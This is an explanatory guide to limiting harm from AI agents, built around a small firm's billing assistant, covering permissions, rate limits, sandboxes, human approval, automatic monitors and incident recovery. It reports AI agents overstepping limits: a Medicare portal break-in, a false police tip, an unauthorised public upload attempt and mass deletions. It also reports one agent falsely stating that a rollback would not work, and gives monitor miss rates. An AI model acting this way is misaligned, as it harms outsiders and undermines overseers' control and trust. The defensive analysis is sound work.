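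Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where there are past cases to learn from. They accept that it probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. The sceptics have the better case on absolute probabilities of catastrophe. Their objections are weaker against a calculation like the one for the billing assistant, which has few steps and some inputs that a firm can measure, although the firm would still have to guess how likely the assistant is to make harmful requests.

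### What an estimate is still good for

Some conclusions hold even if most of the inputs are wrong. Delayed deletion cuts the billing assistant's expected loss by a factor of 50, because it reduces the damage from $2 million to $40,000. That factor doesn't depend on whether the assistant makes one harmful request a year or a thousand, or on what share of the barriers' failures have a common cause. The manager can therefore compare measures without knowing the true level of risk.

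An estimate also shows which unknown is most worth investigating. The manager can check the estimate against events, which isn't possible in the same way with a judgement that the risk is "moderate". If the logs show 30 attempts to delete every invoice in the first three months, the assumption of ten a year was too low and the manager should redo the calculation.

The main danger is that people trust a number more because it looks exact. Touzet and colleagues favour quantitative estimates but warn about this. They also reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. It starts with naming the hazard, moves through the worst case, plausible upper bounds and a best estimate, and ends with curves that show how likely each size of loss is and how sure the analysts are. Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI. A twelve-person firm has no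 data for such curves, and even its best estimate would be mostly guesswork.

The manager should therefore write down the maximum damage first, which is $2 million without a working bin and $40,000 with one, and put the expected loss beside it as a range. Without a working bin, the expected loss ranges from $2,000 a year if the barriers share no weakness to $100,000 a year if half their failures are shared. Both figures assume ten accidental requests a year and an assistant that doesn't keep trying.

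## Choosing measures that limit the harm

The repair firm's manager has to choose measures that make a loss through the billing assistant smaller or less likely. Haddon's list gives the manager options beyond a stricter instruction to the assistant. His last two strategies, rescue and repair, apply once the damage has begun. The other eight each have a counterpart for an AI agent.

### Connecting less and holding less

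Haddon's first strategy is to avoid creating the hazard, which for an agent means not connecting it to a system. The billing assistant doesn't need a web browser for either of its tasks, so the manager can remove the browser along with its saved logins. That stops any harm the assistant could have done through the browser, whatever its goal, but a person then has to look up anything the assistant would have found online. As a compromise, some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies.

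In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, because dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent. For example, the repair firm would have few late payments to chase if its customers paid by card when the engineer finished. Disconnecting a system fails if the agent has another route to it, or if a colleague reconnects it to get a job done.

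The second strategy is to reduce the amount of the hazard. The assistant could pay out as much as $60,000 in refunds because the firm lets money build up in its payment account. If the manager moved everything above $3,000 to a separate bank account each evening, the assistant could pay out at most $3,000 plus the day's takings. Someone would have to move money back before a large refund. The measure would fail if the payment service automatically refilled the account whenever it ran low, because the assistant could then pay out more than the balance.

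### Least privilege with short-lived credentials

Haddon's third strategy is to prevent the release of a hazard. The firm can do this by withdrawing the permission that would release it. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The manager's inventory already shows which permissions the assistant doesn't need, and some, such as permission to issue refunds, take a minute to remove.

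Deleting invoices is harder to rule out, because the accounting service offers only one kind of key, and that key also allows deletion. A developer could write a small program that holds the key and accepts only requests to read an invoice. The assistant would have access to the program but not the key, so a request to delete an invoice would fail. The program would take time to write and maintain, and it wouldn't prevent deletion if the assistant could open the file where the key is kept.

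The companion report on agentic risk management in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* extends least privilege to how long an agent keeps its access. It recommends matching the agent's permissions to its current task and issuing credentials that expire. When a customer asks about invoice 1042, for example, the host program could request a token that allows reading that customer's invoices for ten minutes. The accounting service would reject the token after that, and the next customer's question would need a new one.

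Short-lived credentials are most useful against access that people have forgotten. With a seven-day limit, the assistant's leftover permission to issue refunds would have expired in January, and the token that PocketOS's agent found might have expired too. But they do little to stop an agent from misusing a permission during the task it was meant for, so for high-leverage actions, what a credential allows matters more than how long it lasts. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same powers would have been long enough.

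The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent whose permissions are too broad. Its job is to install security updates, but it can change any file on the company's devices. When someone outside the IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, it does both. The agencies also warn about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an agent can then keep using a permission after someone has withdrawn it.

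Agents can also undermine least privilege when they help to set permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. An automatic check stopped it. The cyber agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, which is sensible but might not have covered this case, because the agent may have been setting up access for someone else. A firm should therefore prevent agents from granting any permissions at all, if it can.

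Narrow permissions can make an agent much less useful. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that some business customers of the coding tool Cursor had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. The Frontier Model Forum also lists permissions that last only for one task as an open research question, partly because they fit poorly with recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day. Narrow permissions interfere less when the work is predictable. The billing assistant does the same two jobs every day, so the firm can set its permissions once and seldom think about them, whereas a coding agent may need a different tool every hour.

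### Limits on rate and amount

Haddon's fourth strategy is to change the rate at which the hazard is released. A firm can do this by limiting how much an agent may do in a day. The most it can then lose before anyone notices is:

greatest loss = daily limit × days between checks

If the payment service lets the assistant refund up to $500 a day, and the manager reviews the refunds every five working days, the firm can lose at most $2,500 before someone can stop the assistant. In Christiano's terms, the limit makes a high-stakes permission low-stakes.

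The limit should apply to the quantity that determines the harm, such as the number of invoices deleted. A limit of ten requests a day doesn't help if one request can delete every invoice. The limit should also be set in the service itself, because if each tool had a separate limit, an agent with two tools that reach the same account could refund twice as much. And the service has to enforce the limit. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit, but it didn't stop any orders.

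Another of Anthropic's internal cases shows how much a rate limit can reduce the damage. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check caught the commands. If the check had missed them, a limit of 20 units an hour would have kept the first hour's shutdowns to about 1% of the units.

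Limits cause trouble when the firm has a legitimate reason to do a lot at once. If a faulty part forces it to refund 60 customers in a week, someone has to raise the limit and then remember to lower it. A limit also can't stop an agent that does a little harm every day, and it hardly helps against leaks, because one email can contain the whole customer list. The Singapore companion report recommends rate limits but doesn't specify how high they should be. A firm could start by setting each limit slightly above the total for its busiest ordinary day of the past year.

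### Separating the agent from what it could damage

Firms usually apply the fifth strategy, separation, by letting an agent work on a test copy of a system. PocketOS and Replit both lost live data during test work, so the test copy also needs its own credentials that don't work on the live system. The firm has to keep the two systems similar, and a test copy doesn't help when the agent has to work on live records, as the billing assistant does.

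A firm can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The companion report cites Anthropic's view that a sandbox has to restrict both, because an agent could use open access to one to get around the limits on the other. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A sandbox without access to that site would have blocked the attempt without anyone having to judge Claude's intentions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two drawbacks of sandboxes. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

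For work on live data, the firm can keep private data separate from tools that could send it outside. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposed rule that an agent should never have private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to communicate externally all at once. The billing assistant has all three, because it can open personnel files, reads emails from strangers and can write to any address. The rule is meant to stop outsiders from hijacking an agent through hidden instructions, but withholding private data also limits a misaligned agent, because an assistant that can't open the personnel files can't send them to anyone.

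### Asking a person first

Haddon's sixth strategy is to put a barrier between the hazard and what it could damage. For an agent, the barrier is a check outside the AI model, most familiarly a person who approves each action. The approver can stop harm that nobody wrote a rule against, but only if they read the request and recognise the danger.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has asked its users for such approval many millions of times. Users accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The important number is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse.

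Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check in which another AI model reviews actions before they run. The published counts break down as follows.

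| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. Almost every request is harmless, so people learn that they can approve without reading, and human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as harmless requests accumulate.

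This changes the estimate for the repair firm, which assumed that the manager's approval would fail 1% of the time. If the manager were no better than the testers, approval would fail 86% of the time, and nearly all the protection would come from the rule against bulk deletion. Even if that rule still failed only 1% of the time and shared no weakness with the manager's approval, the expected loss would rise from $2,000 a year to about $173,000.

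The manager might not do so badly. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and nothing dangerous would happen if they approved. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers' stakes were the same throughout.

Many users had also turned off approval prompts for some or all commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all approval. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73% of agents' tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, but given these settings, that doesn't mean a person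 examined 73% of them.

Approval should work better if people are asked less often and about more important things. The same users who rejected 3% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a firm that required approval only for irreversible actions would see about eight requests per thousand tool calls. Each request should state the effect in plain words, such as "delete 1,900 invoices". The manager should not rely on approval alone, because even fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six.

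Experienced users often supervise by watching and interrupting instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code run without any approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupted it nearly twice as often. This can work well when a long task gradually goes wrong, but it can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Letting software check the agent

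Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over a session. The AI model that decides whether to block an action sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision.

The check did worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 occasions when Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't give permission to erase its history.

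If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, it stops and asks a person. This only partly protects against an agent that keeps trying. If the check misses 17% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of the first three gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The real chance is probably lower, since a checker that has refused an action once will often refuse it again.

In the experiment, adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. A person who reviews a few important actions carefully may add much more protection, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

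Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. These checks reduce usefulness only slightly. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests, and Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's similar check interrupts about 7% of conversations.

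### Delayed deletion

The seventh strategy is to change a quality of the hazard. For an agent, this can mean making its actions reversible, for example through delayed deletion. When a service receives a request to delete a record, it hides the record, and a separate process erases it after a waiting period. Until then, anyone with the right permission can restore it.

Unlike approval, delayed deletion doesn't depend on anyone recognising the request as harmful when it arrives. It also barely affects the agent's usefulness, because the record disappears from view immediately and the agent can carry on. The firm pays for some extra storage and keeps personal data for longer, which may be a problem if a customer has asked it to erase their details.

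The waiting period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the loss. Suppose the repair firm compares its invoices with its bank statements once a month. If the assistant deleted an invoice just after a comparison, the firm might not notice for 31 days, by which time a 30-day bin would have erased it. Counting the invoices every week would solve this. Railway's 48-hour delay would be too short for a firm that closes for a long weekend.

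Delayed deletion also fails if the agent's credential can empty the bin, or if the agent overwrites a record instead of deleting it. A service that keeps earlier versions of each record protects against overwriting. The companion report describes a Google Cloud suggestion to group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse a whole group at once, which would help if the assistant had changed 300 invoices over an afternoon. Delay also works for some actions that reach outside the firm. For example, a payment service might hold refunds until the next morning. But nobody can reliably take back an email once it has arrived.

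### Hardening what could be damaged

The eighth strategy, making the firm more resistant to damage, requires no change to the agent. The manager can lock each month's accounts once they are finished, so nobody can alter old invoices without the owner's password. Encrypting the personnel files would make them useless to anyone who received them without the key. A cash reserve that covers six weeks of wages lets the firm absorb a larger loss, whatever causes it.

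These measures cost money or cause inconvenience every month, even if the assistant never does anything wrong. They can also fail without anyone noticing. Encryption doesn't help if the key is on the same drive, and staff may leave the accounts unlocked because they expect to make corrections. A cash reserve doesn't help customers whose details the assistant leaks.

### Training the agent to behave better

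The measures so far restrict what the agent can do or limit the damage. A developer can also train the agent to avoid harmful actions. The cyber agencies recommend training agents in simulations, where they can learn the consequences of their actions without causing real harm. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is unclear, and found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

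The best argument for training is that it can cover situations nobody foresaw. A rule against deleting invoices doesn't apply to a tool that someone connects next month, but a well-trained agent may still avoid using that tool to destroy records. Training also doesn't make the agent less convenient for the repair firm, and an agent that rarely attempts anything harmful triggers fewer blocks and requests for approval.

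A misaligned agent's training has already failed in some respect, which is an argument against relying on training to limit the harm. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, which make bad behaviour less likely, from deterministic ones, such as a limit on which tools an agent can use. A manager can test in a minute whether an agent's access key lets it delete invoices, but can't establish by testing that the agent will never try.

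An experiment that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much each approach contributes. It tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could make coding agents do something harmful. Anthropic reports that, without an outside check, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. With each company's automatic check, the rates fell to 5.8% and zero. The difference between the models was larger than the effect of either check, but OpenAI's check still stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

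These results concern resistance to outside attackers, so they may not carry over to an agent with a bad aim of its own. The attacks were also developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its check. Still, the results support using both approaches. In the repair firm's calculation, training that cut harmful requests from ten a year to one would reduce the expected loss by 90%. Adding a second barrier that stopped 90% of the remaining requests would bring the total reduction to 99%, if the two were independent.

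But training can't lower the maximum damage. An agent that tries to delete the invoices once in a century can still destroy all of them if its key allows it. A firm should therefore use restrictions and reversible actions to guard against losses it couldn't survive, and can rely more on training for the many small decisions that would be too tedious to restrict. An automatic check may also share the agent's faults. Anthropic's check ran on one of its own models, so a flaw in how the company trains its models could affect both the agent and the check.

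### What the 2026 guidance recommends

Three documents from mid-2026 recommend many of these measures. They differ in how much access they would allow.

| | Main advice on access | Main advice on human approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Australian Signals Directorate and partners** | Never grant broad access; use agents only for low-risk tasks | Require approval for high-stakes actions |
| **Singapore companion report** | Give the minimum for the current task, with credentials that expire | Set approval points by risk and reversibility; relax them as the agent proves reliable |
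| **Frontier Model Forum** | Give only what is strictly necessary, but weigh the loss of usefulness | Require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but beware of an "illusion of oversight" |

The companion report is the most specific about who should do what. Agent developers should build limits on tool use and a way to stop the agent that it can't interfere with. The firm that deploys the agent should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud providers should supply isolated environments. Whoever controls the environment is responsible for reversing the agent's effects. In the billing case, that would mostly be the accounting service.

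All of this is advice, and none of the three documents measures how much any of it reduces losses. The companion report calls its own findings exploratory. It also used the cyber agencies' guidance as one of its sources, so the agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures on approval fatigue and automatic checks are measurements, but nearly all of them come from companies that sell the checks. The case for least privilege and delayed deletion is simpler, because an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have and a firm can restore a record that still exists.

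The advice to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable is reasonable for reminders but risky for deletions, because a clean record can't rule out a rare failure. The companion report states that it doesn't address agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while functioning as designed. Many of its measures would still limit what such an agent could do, but an assessor can't cite the report as evidence that those measures are enough.

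### Why firms grant broad access anyway

Narrow access delays work when the agent stops and someone has to fix its permissions. People notice the delay immediately but don't see the losses that narrow access prevents. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and never reviews that access.

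Anthropic says that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it propose about 25% more code changes than those who don't. The users may have been more productive already, so the figure doesn't show that fewer interruptions caused the difference. But a manager who believes they did has a strong reason to remove anything that slows the agent down.

The people who save time by granting broad access often do not bear the resulting losses. The rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion had no say in what the agent could reach. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams. Few firms require everyone to do the same.

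The owners of the repair firm face a similar problem. With a tenth of the barriers' failures shared, the expected loss was $21,600 a year. If the owners can lose only the $500,000 they have invested, and staff and creditors bear the rest of the $2 million loss, the owners' share of the expected loss is about $5,400 a year. A safeguard that cost $8,000 a year and removed the risk would be well worth it for the whole group, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

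Insurance or legal liability could correct this by making whoever grants the access pay for more of the harm. According to the companion report, methods for pricing agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them are still at an early stage. For now, a reviewer can ask who would bear the loss if the agent misused each permission, and whether those people had any part in granting it.

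## Noticing harm in time and recovering from it

Haddon's last two strategies, rescue and repair, apply after the other eight have failed, and neither can start until somebody notices the damage. For an AI agent, rescue means stopping it, withdrawing its credentials and warning anyone it could still hurt. Repair means restoring records, correcting false statements and compensating the people harmed.

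Stopping the agent doesn't always stop the harm. If the repair firm's billing assistant has scheduled 300 wrong reminders for Monday morning, the mail service will send them even if the manager switches the assistant off on Sunday. A recovery plan should therefore list the services where actions may still be waiting and the steps for cancelling them.

### Whether people can step in

Williams and Yampolskiy use four measures to judge whether people could intervene before a malfunction becomes an accident:

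- **Time delay** is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect. A rough answer, such as "minutes" or "days", is enough.
- **Observability** is how well people can see the state of the system, from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for one that is trivial to understand.
- **Human attention** is how many hours a day someone spends monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong. If nobody monitors it regularly, it is the time between checks.
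- **Correctability** is how easily an operator can manage a failure, from 0 for impossible to 5 for trivial. It is high if people can turn the AI off without disrupting anything, or can switch quickly to a backup.

People can prevent the harm only if they are faster than it is:

time until someone looks + time to recognise the problem + time to stop it < time delay

Suppose the billing assistant might either delete every invoice or wrongly mark some unpaid ones as paid. The second error stops reminders for those invoices, and the firm runs short of cash some weeks later. The manager checks the assistant's work every Friday. The two errors compare as follows, using invented scores.

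| | Deleting every invoice | Marking unpaid invoices as paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Time delay** | Seconds | Weeks |
| **Observability** | 5, because the list is empty | 1, because each record looks normal |
| **Human attention** | Weekly | Weekly |
| **Correctability** | 5, because staff can send reminders by hand | 5, for the same reason |
| **Repairing the damage** | Restore the invoices, if the 30-day bin works | Compare the invoices with bank statements, then chase the late payments |

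Nobody can step in during the deletion. The manager has several Fridays to stop the false payments, but won't notice them by just reading the emails that the assistant has sent. Only a check against the bank statements would reveal them.

The last row is not one of the four measures. Williams and Yampolskiy's correctability is mostly about replacing the AI, so they give a robot vacuum cleaner the top score because its owner can sweep the floor by hand. But sweeping won't bring back a ring that the robot picked up and the owner threw out with the dust. An assessor should therefore score separately whether the damage can be repaired.

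Williams and Yampolskiy recommend adding an oversight component or a monitoring procedure if the time delay is very small and observability or attention is poor. An alert to the manager would arrive too late to stop the deletion, so the component would have to block the request.

They also recommend keeping a non-AI backup when correctability is low and people can't take the system offline. The repair firm could print a list of unpaid invoices every week and make sure someone still knows how to send reminders. Staff can easily lose that knowledge, because people pay less attention to a system and understand it less as it becomes more automated. The manager's attention score should therefore come from recent weeks, not the careful first month.

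Users can also stop paying attention to an agent entirely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which a user asked an agent to connect to another computer, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable.

Bad information can be worse than none. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further. An agent's account of what it has done can also mislead people. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that the rollback wouldn't work. The manager should therefore check the accounting service directly before deciding what to repair.

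### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

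Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it had behaved almost perfectly in Anthropic's invented scenarios. It needed no hacking skill to send the tip, because anyone on the web could use the form. A list of the permissions Anthropic had granted would not have included the police site, but the model could reach it through ordinary web access.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Fortune didn't report that the tip named anyone.

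The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The police also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to the Business Times. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of incident, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and says that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

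Anthropic seems to be right that the delay did little harm, but that was because the tip was marked as spam, which Anthropic did not control. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent 81 days on a false lead before anyone corrected it, so they had good reason to object to the delay.

Part of the explanation may be how Anthropic checked its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before the company disclosed the tip, says that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts from the rest afterwards. Sampling works much better for recurring faults than for isolated ones. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, it has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears only once, but a 90% chance of sampling at least one instance of a fault that appears in 22 transcripts.

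Anthropic has since built a monitor for high-risk tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, so it might not react when the model submits a form on a page it was supposed to visit. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access is the more dependable measure, but it prevents Anthropic from using these evaluations to see how the model behaves on real websites.

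### The breach of a Medicare portal

The other case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

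Nobody has shown that this agent was weak. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it created access for itself that nobody had authorized. The breach is poor evidence of what a weak agent could do, but the delay that followed could happen with any agent.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The government has not published the findings of its own review, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly anyone confirmed these statements.

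| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | At most 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| **11 September** | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of it | About 92 |

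OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which helps to explain why finding it took 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to report the breach, which is harder to excuse because it already knew what had happened. It sent the report to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about, so for most of those three months anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

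Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

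The Australian government also accepted 18 recommendations from its AI review. Bot Mutiny's headline, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), goes further than the recommendation the article quotes, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the published review creates no new duty.

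The effect of a reporting deadline would depend on when it starts. If a company had to report within, say, three days of discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by mid-August at the latest. But the rule would not have led to earlier discovery. A company that seldom reviewed its agents' work would find few incidents to report, so the rule would also need to require companies to review that work.

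In both cases the company that ran the agent discovered the problem, rather than the organisation affected. That is likely to be common, because a police force has no reason to suspect that an odd tip came from an AI company's test. Whoever deploys an agent should therefore decide in advance who will contact outsiders and how. For the repair firm, this could be a page of phone numbers for its bank, software suppliers and largest customers.

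### What an investigator needs

Once the damage is under control, somebody has to find out why it happened, or the repair may leave the cause in place. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors from how the agent handled the task. They use "cognitive" for faults visible in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

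| | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| **System factors** | Bad training data, poor standing instructions, faulty code between the model and its tools | The standing instructions, logs from that code, system documentation and a list of recent changes |
| **Contextual factors** | An unclear request, too much access, false information on a web page | The user's request, what the agent read, and each tool's permissions, errors and state before and after |
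| **Cognitive errors** | Overlooking a warning, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad plan, carrying out a good plan badly | The model's written reasoning, its actions and their times |

The written reasoning, actions and times help with all three groups, so they are the most important records to keep. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision, so an investigator may also need to rerun the task on the same version of the model.

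For the Philadelphia tip, a system factor might be training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it should have stopped. The contextual factors included an open-ended task and live web access. The cognitive error is harder to identify. If the model didn't realise that the form went to real police, it misunderstood the situation and was mistaken rather than misaligned. If it did realise this and sent the tip anyway, it made a bad decision and was misaligned. The published accounts don't show which error occurred, but the model's reasoning might.

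Public incident databases seldom hold such records, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Companies have the records but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, have little incentive to share everything they find. The researchers recommend that incident reports leave out or redact sensitive material, and that companies keep the full records for investigators who ask.

The records must also still exist when someone notices the harm. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. OpenAI may have needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed only in September. A company with only 30 days of logs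 could not have reconstructed an incident it discovered so late.

The repair firm should therefore keep its logs for longer than its slowest check takes to reveal a problem. If it compares invoices with bank statements monthly, 90 days would leave some time to investigate. It should store the logs where the assistant can't change them. They will contain customers' emails, which is a reason to limit who can read them and to delete them after 90 days.

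### People who never agreed to the deployment

The repair firm chose to use an agent and benefits from it, but its customers and former employees had no say in the decision. Williams and Yampolskiy consider harm to such outsiders a much greater ethical concern, because they can't distance themselves from the risk and may not know about it. If an AI system could do outsiders significant damage, they call an ethics committee "absolutely necessary". A firm with twelve staff can't realistically set one up, but the manager could ask someone with no stake in the project, such as the firm's accountant, to read the inventory on behalf of the people whose details it covers.

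A false accusation shows why outsiders are harder to protect, since a person's reputation can't be restored from a backup. Suppose an agent sends the police a tip that names someone, and a detective takes it seriously. The police may question the person, and neighbours or an employer may hear about it. The company can withdraw the tip in a minute, but the withdrawal won't reach everyone who heard the accusation, and some of those it reaches won't believe it.

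The person may not know that the tip exists, let alone that an AI agent wrote it, so they also depend on others to begin the repair. The company has to tell every recipient that the tip was false, ask them to correct their records and pass on the correction, and give the person a contact who can confirm in writing what happened. This works better in the first week than after 81 days, when the accusation may have spread to people nobody can trace.

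Money can compensate for some of the harm. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the legal scholar Lior's proposal that whoever creates a risk disproportionate to any the victim created should be liable for the result. Someone named in a false tip has created no risk, so the principle clearly favours them. But they can claim compensation only if they can find out which company ran the agent, which again depends on the company keeping records and disclosing what it finds.

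### Losses that no recovery plan covers

A recovery plan can restore data, but it can't undo what happened to people while the data was missing. PocketOS recovered its database within days, but rental customers had already arrived to find no record of their bookings. If a clinic lost its appointment list for the same weekend, a patient might miss treatment that would have worked only then. A recovery plan also can't reverse a death or a permanent injury.

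Disclosure is also permanent. A firm can replace a leaked password, but an employee can't replace a leaked medical history.

Sometimes nobody can identify the people harmed. If the assistant sends out a file and the logs don't show which one, the firm can't warn the people whose information it contains. In other cases, the firm that should pay for the harm no longer exists. If the assistant deletes the repair firm's invoices and the firm closes as a result, no one may be left to answer customers' complaints or compensate them.

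Backups or insurance should not lower the manager's estimate of the maximum damage from losses like these. The firm has to prevent them, for instance by moving the personnel files off the drive that the billing assistant can read.
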